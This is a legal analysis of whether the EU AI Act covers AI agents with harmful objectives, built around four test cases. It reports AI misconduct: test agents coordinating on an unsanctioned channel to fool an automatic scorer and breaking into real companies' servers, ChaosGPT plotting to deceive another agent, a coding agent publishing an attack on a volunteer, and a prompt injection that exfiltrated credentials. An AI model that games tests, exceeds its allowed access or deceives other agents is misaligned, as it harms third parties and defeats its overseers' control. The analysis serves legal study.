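# Regulating autonomous AI agents with harmful objectives under general-purpose and high-risk AI law

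## Agents with harmful goals and the laws that might apply

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and individuals use them for everyday errands. Somebody can also give an agent a harmful objective in one sentence of ordinary text. A harmful objective is a goal whose achievement is itself a harm, such as cheating pensioners out of their savings.

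No major AI statute was written with harmful agents in mind. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many products. It has another set for AI systems, the working products, with the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Several US states and South Korea have also passed AI laws, and criminal law and liability law apply whether or not a computer is involved. Whether any of these laws cover an agent with a harmful objective depends a good deal on who set the goal, when they set it, and which model they used.

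### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs the next step, such as a web search or a command to run. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. The tools determine what the agent can affect in the outside world. Its memory may be just text files that it writes and later rereads.

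An agent's goal is also text. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a small vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run in the company's office in 2025. Claude's instructions were to stock what employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and turn a profit. If someone replaced the instruction to turn a profit with one to overcharge any customer who seems confused, the program, model and tools would stay the same, so an inspector would not find the change by examining the code.

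Some agents can rewrite the text that steers them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, keeps a plain-English file that describes the agent's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes a copy of this file, which also serves as part of the agent's memory and includes an invitation for the agent to update it over time. After a month, the agent's instructions may therefore differ from the ones a person typed on the first day.

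Developers of commercial models train them to refuse many harmful requests and often add filters, so a one-sentence harmful instruction does not always work. But users can sometimes persuade a model to comply, and anyone with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, run and alter, can try to remove the refusals with further training.

### ChaosGPT

The best-known attempt to give an agent a harmful objective dates from April 2023 and was closer to a stunt than a threat. It used Auto-GPT, then a new open-source program that split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them, usually to develop a business idea. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, a user ran a modified version on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI sold access to. The user gave it a name, a character ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI")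 and five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate humanity and become immortal. The program then ran in "continuous mode", in which it keeps going by itself until it has accomplished its task.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* recounts how the agent, ChaosGPT, searched Google for the most destructive weapon and learned from a news article that it was the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961. ChaosGPT then tweeted about the bomb to attract followers with similar interests. It also started a second AI agent to research deadly weapons. When the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. Its only output in the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

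ChaosGPT could run code and browse the web, so a lack of tools does not fully explain the result. It also planned poorly. Each step led to another search or post, and none moved from reading about a bomb to obtaining one. The second agent's refusal also mattered, because that agent came from the same family of models and no one had told it to be destructive. Agents are now far more capable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, and many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do the same.

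### Three origins of harm

ChaosGPT had a harmful goal because its user wrote one. A builder can also give an agent a harmful goal before anyone else uses it. Harmful goals set by people are the central case for a law on harmful objectives, but agents also do harm in two other ways, and laws that depend on intention or foreseeable use may treat these quite differently.

An outsider may hijack the agent. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an attacker who planted hidden instructions in a web page. An agent browsing the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an external server. For a few steps the agent pursued the attacker's goal, though neither its builder nor its user had asked for anything wrong.

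An agent may also pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. In the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources on them. A smaller but real example came in February 2026 from an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun, whose job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When a volunteer on one project rejected its code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on the volunteer. Its anonymous operator later denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand.

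It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. The volunteer, who writes The Shamblog, put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. These odds are the judgement of one person, who was also the target of the attack. If the operator did direct it, the same post was the work of an agent with a harmful objective. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An investigator without the operator's logs would have had little more evidence than the volunteer did.

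### Four test cases

Four cases make it easier to compare what different laws catch. The first three are invented, although the first follows ChaosGPT closely.

In Case 1, a private person pays for ordinary access to a commercial model, connects it to a free agent program and gives it a destructive goal. The person is not running a business or serving a customer, and the agent may well produce no result. The model's developer did not intend this use.

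Case 2 is a criminal group whose agent defrauds elderly people. The group downloads an open-weight model, alters it so that it no longer refuses, and builds an agent that wins its victims' trust and persuades them to send money. The intention is plain and the harm is serious, but regulation is difficult in practice because the group will not fill in compliance paperwork and the model's original developer has no control over the altered copy. The group can also use a powerful model. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in the summer of 2026 that developers had ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, above leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a blind coding leaderboard.

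In Case 3, a company's recruitment agent has a secret instruction to reject applicants of one ethnic origin. The agent is otherwise ordinary and lawful. The company is easy to find and the agent has a recognised commercial purpose, but the harm is hard to detect because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

Case 4 covers real break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the larger break-in on July 21. That month, the company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with safeguards reduced so that the test would show the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a test target, but a large group instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

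Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

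Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have solved. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from that group. OpenAI first said that the models had been after the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their account of motive is better supported because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. On either account, the agents carried out the attack to pass a test. Some joined it even though they had recognised in their reasoning that Hugging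 Face lay outside their task.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs, and in each run a single agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

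Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it anyway. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it judged the behaviour to be misaligned because the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has engaged METR to investigate independently.

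Nobody gave the agents in case 4 a harmful goal. They were told to break into test targets and harmed real companies while trying to do this well. A rule that covers this case must therefore apply because of what a capable agent is able to do, whatever anyone intended, while one that covers only cases 1 to 3 may depend on intent. The testing also raises separate legal questions, including whether the companies had to report the break-ins and whether the AI Act covers such tests, since it excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

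### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and to systems whose output people use in the EU.

The AI Act's original track covers AI systems and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine forbidden practices at the highest risk level, including harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are the next level down, and they face strict requirements because of the product they belong to or their intended use. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, which is the setting of case 3. Most other systems have light duties or none.

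Lawmakers added a second set of rules, for general-purpose models, late in the negotiations. The most capable of these models may present what the Act calls "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their developers have extra duties to assess and reduce this risk, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but an agent usually falls under both tracks. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, since it usually has some form of interface, is also an AI system. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" without restricting what they are, so an agent instructed to destroy humanity can meet the definition on the same terms as an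 agent with a harmless goal.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to most agents but argue that it fits them badly. In their reading, the Act rests on the tacit assumptions that a system's boundaries can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides clearly among the people involved. A destructive goal that a user types in months after the sale breaks the assumption of stable risk. Case 2 strains the assumption about responsibility, because the people who gave the agent its goal are in hiding. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

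Most duties under the Act fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the company in case 3 bought its recruitment agent, the seller is the provider and the company is the deployer. If it commissioned the agent and runs it under its own name, it is both. The person in case 1 is probably not a deployer, because the definition excludes purely personal, non-professional use.

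The Act's duties begin at different times, and the EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on July 27. It postponed the high-risk rules to the two fixed dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, but kept the date on which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers.

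| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions |
| August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content |
| December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
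| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems embedded in products |

The developer of the commercial model in case 1 therefore already has duties that the AI Office can enforce. The recruitment agent in case 3 belongs to a category the Act expressly treats as high-risk, but neither the company nor its supplier has to meet the high-risk requirements before December 2027.

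## Which agents and which people the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to a harmful agent only if the agent is something the Act regulates and a person or company holds a role that carries duties. Article 2 also excludes several kinds of system and activity. Almost any agent meets the definition of an AI system, but the roles and exclusions cause more difficulty, above all in cases 1 and 4.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

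The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) begins with "a machine-based system", which for an agent means the whole working product. Under recital 97 (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles), a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This requirement is easy to meet. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), even a demonstration on a researcher's website can count as an AI system. A hobbyist's combination of a free agent program and a rented model therefore counts too.

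The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read this as covering everything from an agent that needs a person's approval for each action to one that needs none. ChaosGPT in its continuous mode needed no approval.

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so an agent that never changes still qualifies. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's growing memory as adaptiveness, but they dismiss as science fiction a system that changes its own goals without outside control. That dismissal seems too quick, because OpenClaw agents can already rewrite the file that describes their character. But an agent can meet the definition whether or not it can change its own goals.

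The phrase that matters most for harmful agents is "for explicit or implicit objectives", which requires a system to have objectives, harmful or not. A goal that a user types in is explicit. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down but that the system's behaviour shows, such as fooling the automatic scorer in case 4. Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The agent in case 3, whose actual objective is to keep out one ethnic group, is an AI system even if the company's documents describe it as a neutral screening tool.

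Finally, the system must use inference to work out what output to produce from its input, and that output must be able to affect "physical or virtual environments". Inference separates AI from ordinary automation. The agent in case 2 is an AI system because it reads each victim's reply and works out what to write next. A fixed script that sends the same fraudulent email to 10,000 addresses is not, however much harm it does. Nannini and colleagues think the reference to environments describes well what sets agents apart from models that only produce text, because an agent's tools let it change things outside itself.

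The European Commission also considers Article 3(1) and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) sufficient to cover agents without a separate category. It says only what is "typically" true of agents, because people use the word for quite different things. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers left the term out on purpose, to avoid revising the definition whenever the technology changed.

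When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and each may have its own provider. In case 1, the commercial developer is responsible for the model, but that does not settle whether anyone is responsible for the agent. Even if someone is, most duties apply only if the agent is high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

### Case 1: the private person

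To count as a provider, the person in case 1 must have developed the agent and then placed it on the market or put it into service under their own name or trademark. Assembling an agent from existing parts is arguably development, especially if the person also modifies the program, as ChaosGPT's creator did. But the person has not placed the agent on the market, because Article 3(10) requires supply in the course of a commercial activity and they have not supplied it to anyone.

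"Putting into service" is harder to rule out. Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" and does not mention commerce. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the term could extend to non-business settings. Read literally, the definition covers someone who builds an agent at home in Lyon and switches it on.

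A court would probably not treat an anonymous hobbyist as a provider under the Act, but the text leaves some room for it. The phrase "under its own name or trademark" suits a company that brands a product and fits an anonymous hobbyist badly, and "supply" usually involves two parties. The Act also defines intended purpose by reference to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and a hobbyist has probably written none of these.

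Whether the person is a provider or a deployer matters because the exclusion for private use in Article 2(10) applies only to deployers. It lifts the obligations of deployers who are natural persons engaged in a purely personal, non-professional activity. If a court did decide that the person was a provider, the exclusion would not apply, but the practical effect would be small. Unless the agent were high-risk, the person would mainly have to respect the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

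A person who uses an agent under their own authority is a deployer unless they use it "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", according to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*. This exception does not require the activity to be lawful or harmless, so it seems to cover someone who uses an agent to try to destroy humanity in their spare time and without pay.

The best counter-argument is that an agent that acts on strangers goes beyond its user's private sphere, so its use is not "personal". This argument relies on an analogy with EU data protection law, which has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice of the EU has read that exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. But applying the same reasoning to the AI Act could turn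 everyone whose personal AI assistant emails a stranger into a deployer. A court could avoid this by denying the exemption only to criminal uses, although the Act does not make this distinction. No court has decided how far the AI Act's exemption goes.

The person in case 1 is probably neither a provider nor a deployer. They would be a provider if they charged others for access to the agent, and a deployer if they ran a shop and used the agent against a competitor, because they would then be acting professionally. As the case stands, the Act applies to the company that developed the model, which did not intend this use, but probably not to the person who wrote the goal.

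### The exclusions in Article 2

Private use is one of five exclusions that could matter for a harmful agent.

| Provision | What it excludes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose must be exclusive |
| Article 2(6) | AI systems and models for scientific research and development | This must be the sole purpose, both in development and in use |
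| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service | Does not cover testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 2(10) | Obligations of deployers in purely personal, non-professional activity | Natural persons only; no relief for providers |
| Article 2(12) | AI systems released under free and open-source licences | Does not cover high-risk systems, or systems subject to the prohibitions or the transparency rules |

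The military exclusion, which Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* also sets out, is the clearest example of a case where the Act does not cover an agent with a harmful objective. An intelligence service could tell an agent to disable another country's power grid, and the agent would be outside the Act because of who ordered the attack and why. None of the four cases falls under this exclusion on the stated facts. If the group in case 2 turned out to be working for a state security service, it might try to rely on the exclusion, but an agent that also defrauded pensioners for the group's own profit would not have an exclusively military or security purpose.

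The open-source exclusion may help the developers of the free agent program in case 1, but it does not apply to systems subject to the transparency rules, which cover many agents. It also covers only AI systems, so the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model cannot use it to avoid the rules for models.

The criminals in case 2 cannot use the open-source exclusion either. They have released nothing under an open licence, and downloading an open-weight model does not make the agent they build from it an open-source system. They cannot easily call their fraud "non-professional" when they live off the proceeds. They are therefore deployers, and probably also providers, since they built the agent for their own use. Moving abroad would not take them out of the Act, since messages to a pensioner in Lyon should count as output used in the EU under Article 2(1)(c). The Act covers this group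 on paper, but they are hard to find. No exclusion applies to the company in case 3.

The exclusion for scientific research mainly concerns laboratories. Pistillo reads it narrowly because Article 2(6) exempts only systems and models that developers made "specifically" for research, with research as their "sole" purpose. A general model that researchers happen to use does not qualify. Recital 25, reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer, supports this reading. It keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act and addresses "product-oriented" research separately.

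The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes research from product development by both scale and purpose. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Applied to AI, this test would exempt small experiments that do not feed into a product. One of Pistillo's examples is a model that researchers train to have a hidden objective so that others can practise detecting it. An agent with a harmful objective can thus be lawful research material that the Act does not regulate.

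The chemicals analogy is a poor one to rely on too heavily because, as Pistillo concedes, pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. But even under a broad definition of science, a model that a company also means to sell would not meet the "sole purpose" condition. In case 4, Article 2(6) could at most exempt a model like Anthropic's internal research model, and only if Anthropic had trained it purely for science. Article 2(8) gives the companies a better argument.

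### Case 4: models still in testing

The break-ins in case 4 happened during tests, and MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were unreleased. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers argue the Act therefore does not cover the tests.

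Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from its definition of a general-purpose model, so an unreleased model in testing may not legally be one. Under recital 97, the duties of model providers apply once a model is on the market. Recital 25 extends the Act's exclusion for testing to product-oriented research, so a company does not lose it by having a commercial motive. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. That view would help explain why events in a laboratory may fall outside the Act.

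The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. The lifecycle argument is strongest for models that the company eventually sells, while the internal-use argument could extend to models it never releases.

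#### The lifecycle argument

The Act's articles support this argument. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* traces the lifecycle idea to recitals 114 and 115, under which these providers must manage risk and protect their models throughout the lifecycle. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets, or they expect it to meet, a threshold of training compute, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. A developer can cross that threshold long before release. These provisions would have little point if the Act covered nothing a developer did before release.

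Article 2(8) can be reconciled with them. One way is to impose no duties on testing itself, but to hold the provider of any model that reaches the market responsible for how it managed risk before release. If OpenAI later sold one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, careless testing could then breach its duties for that model. It would still be unclear whether the breach occurs at the time of the test or only once the model is on sale. The company could also avoid responsibility by abandoning the model.

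The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) may close part of that gap. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the rule that whatever the original provider develops from one large pre-training run remains the same model, whether the work takes place before or after market placement. If a company already sells one version of a model and is testing an unreleased version from the same run, the guidelines treat the model as already on the market, so the company can hardly rely on an exclusion for testing before market placement. The same would be true of any model in Anthropic's tests that customers could already buy. The outcome in case 4 may therefore depend on which training run each model came from. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and a company could argue that they define "model" too broadly.

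#### The internal-use argument

If no customer ever receives a model, the Commission needs its other argument, which centres on recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Pistillo reasons that an internal agent in regular use could therefore bring its model under the Act without a sale. Putting a system into service includes own use, and companies normally turn their internal models into systems by giving them tools and other components. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of market placement.

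Under the same recital, the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the rights of natural persons are not affected. Both conditions must hold. The companies could argue that an isolated security test is purely internal. The Commission could answer that testing is essential to selling an advanced model, and that an attack on outside servers that obtains private data may well affect people's rights. The facts of case 4 favour the Commission on the second condition, provided some of the data concerned individuals.

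But the internal-use argument may not cover a company testing its own model, because putting into service means first use for a system's intended purpose, and finding out what a model can do is not obviously such a use. An agent that writes code for OpenAI's engineers every day fits recital 97 much better than one that the company is examining for a week. Pistillo accepts that internal use does not fit easily within the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and calls the whole matter an open question. The Court of Justice also uses recitals to interpret a provision but does not let them override it, which limits the arguments on both sides, since both rely on recital 97.

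It is also unclear whether a test by staff in California could count as own use "in the Union" under Article 3(11). The Commission might instead argue that the agents' output reached the EU. It has asked the companies whether the breaches hit any organisations based there, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), and MLex mentions a later incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. However, recital 22 refers to output that is *intended* for use in the EU, and nobody at either company intended these attacks.

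#### Was it real-world testing?

Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act's definition of that term may not cover these incidents, even though the agents attacked real companies. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary and conducted outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify conformity. This describes a planned real-world trial, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic planned simulations, and their agents got out or were connected to the internet by mistake.

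Read literally, the exception then means that a company that openly tests a system on the public has to follow the Act's rules for such trials, while one that exposes the public by accident can claim the exclusion. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. His reading fits the exception's purpose of keeping the Act in force where a test affects outsiders, but the wording of the definition supports the companies' position.

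Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation soon. He told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exclusion did cover models that escape. Based on the available text, the lifecycle argument is the Commission's stronger one, and it is strongest for models that companies have sold or later sell. A model that a company tests, loses control of and then shelves could well fall outside the Act.

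In early December 2026, The Next Web reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This reasoning resembles the lifecycle argument. No court has ruled on that argument, on whether internal use can count as market placement, or on whether an accidental escape is real-world testing.

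## Forbidden practices and high-risk classification by intended purpose

An agent can fall within the AI Act and still face few duties, because the heaviest ones apply only to certain practices and uses. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, defined mainly by what a system does to people. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, based on the use the provider intended. Neither the bans nor high-risk status depends on how destructive an agent's goal is. The Act therefore bans an agent that manipulates pensioners into giving up their savings, but an agent built to black out a city is probably not even high-risk.

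### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

The European Commission describes two of the nine bans as "particularly relevant" to agents. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both forbid placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but only if several conditions are all met.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
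|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate condition |
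| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, either actual or reasonably likely |

Both bans apply to a system with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. This wording is the closest the Act comes to regulating an agent's goal. An agent told to frighten people into paying has the forbidden objective, while an agent told only to reduce cancellations has the forbidden effect if it learns to use false warnings to stop customers from leaving. Recital 29 adds that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm, so the bans can apply even when an agent pursues a harmless goal by harmful means.

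The company behind the second agent could still argue that Article 5(1)(a) requires "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that nobody at the company chose to deceive anyone. A regulator could answer that the agent selected the false warnings because they worked, but it is unclear whether a machine's selection counts as a purpose. Article 5(1)(b) does not contain the word "purposefully", so this defence would not help a company whose agent had learned to single out confused customers.

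Both bans require significant harm, which excludes ordinary persuasion. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025), the Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It judges significance case by case, considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing €500 could therefore be significant for a pensioner with no savings but not for a wealthy investor.

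A harmful objective does not by itself trigger either ban. One of ChaosGPT's five goals was to manipulate humanity, but its two tweets to 19 followers were not reasonably likely to cause anyone significant harm. The bans also require an actual or attempted effect on human behaviour. The agents in case 4 exploited software weaknesses, so their attacks fall outside both bans. If a hacking agent instead obtained a password by impersonating an employee's manager, Article 5(1)(a) might apply to the impersonation. A court would then have to decide whether the employer's loss counts as harm to "another person".

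### What the bans add in case 2

The fraudsters' agent in case 2 meets the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) fairly easily. It lies about who it is and why it needs money, its victims make payments that they would otherwise have refused, and they lose their savings. Article 5(1)(b) requires the agent to exploit a vulnerability that comes with age, such as failing memory, so a victim's age alone is not enough. The 2025 guidelines give scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity as an example. An alert 70-year-old who is deceived is better protected by Article 5(1)(a), which requires no vulnerability.

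Fraud is already a crime throughout the EU, and a group that ignores criminal law is unlikely to be deterred by a product regulation. The bans are more useful against people who supply the tools. Selling a ready-made scam agent places it on the market, which breaches Article 5 if significant harm is reasonably likely, even if no buyer has contacted a victim yet. A prosecutor would usually have to prove what the seller knew or intended about the buyers' frauds, but an authority enforcing the ban does not, and it can act against the product itself.

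The bans probably matter most for legitimate companies, which regulators can find and fine. According to the European Commission, complying with the bans may require safeguards in the design and development of agents. A company that sells an agent for debt collection or telephone sales therefore has to consider how the agent might learn to treat frightened or confused customers.

Article 5 applies to AI systems, not to models on their own, so the developer of the open-weight model in case 2 does not breach the ban merely because criminals build a scam agent on its model. If the developer also offered the model through a chat service, that service would be a system and the bans would apply to it.

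### The ban that lawmakers added in 2026

The European Union's ninth ban, on non-consensual sexual material and child sexual abuse material, covers misuse more explicitly than the older bans do, so it is a useful comparison for other harmful objectives.

A provider breaches the new ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaches it if the system's design or capabilities make this outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. These safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them. The amendment's recitals mention refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of producing the material. This applies even if the system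 was lawful and the deployer had to defeat its protections.

Under this ban, a person can turn lawful use of a general-purpose agent into a forbidden practice by typing one sentence, at least if that person counts as a deployer. The agent's provider may also be responsible if a simple request was enough to make the agent comply. Lawmakers could have written the same kind of rule for agents that break into computers or sabotage equipment, but they limited the ban to sexual material. The condition about technical modification would also weaken such a rule in case 2. If criminals have to retrain an open-weight model before it will help them, its developer could argue that the modification was significant.

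The new ban applies alongside criminal law. Under the amendment's recitals, member states may still prosecute the same conduct, but where the Act's penalties are criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Most harmful agents do not fall under any ban, but they may still be high-risk. Article 6 has two routes to this status, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain in detail. Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A software agent that runs on a rented server and sends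 emails is not normally part of any such product.

The second route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. It can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but Article 7 of the Act limits additions to the eight existing areas. Adding an area for cyberattacks would require EU lawmakers to amend the Act.

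Under both routes, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as described in the provider's documents and sales material. The provider must assess this purpose before the system reaches the market or enters service. A harmful goal that a user enters later is not part of the purpose the provider assessed. Entering such a goal may be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as a use outside the intended purpose but resulting from foreseeable behaviour. Foreseeable misuse matters once a system is high-risk, but does not normally make it high-risk.

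This reliance on documents suits a manufacturer with a product manual better than the group in case 2, which has probably written no documentation apart from the agent's own instructions. An authority could try to treat those instructions as evidence of the agent's purpose, if it obtained them. A scam agent for sale on a criminal forum would be easier to assess, because the advertisement is promotional material. But even a clear statement that the agent is for defrauding pensioners would not make it high-risk, since Annex III does not list fraud.

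#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as work performance, reliability or behaviour.

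The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Under its draft, a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by dividing an agent into modules and describing each as a minor procedural tool. For example, one module might sort applications, another flag "unusual" ones and a third draft rejections. Authorities would assess the modules as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human approval step does not by itself change the classification, because the system still has the same purpose.

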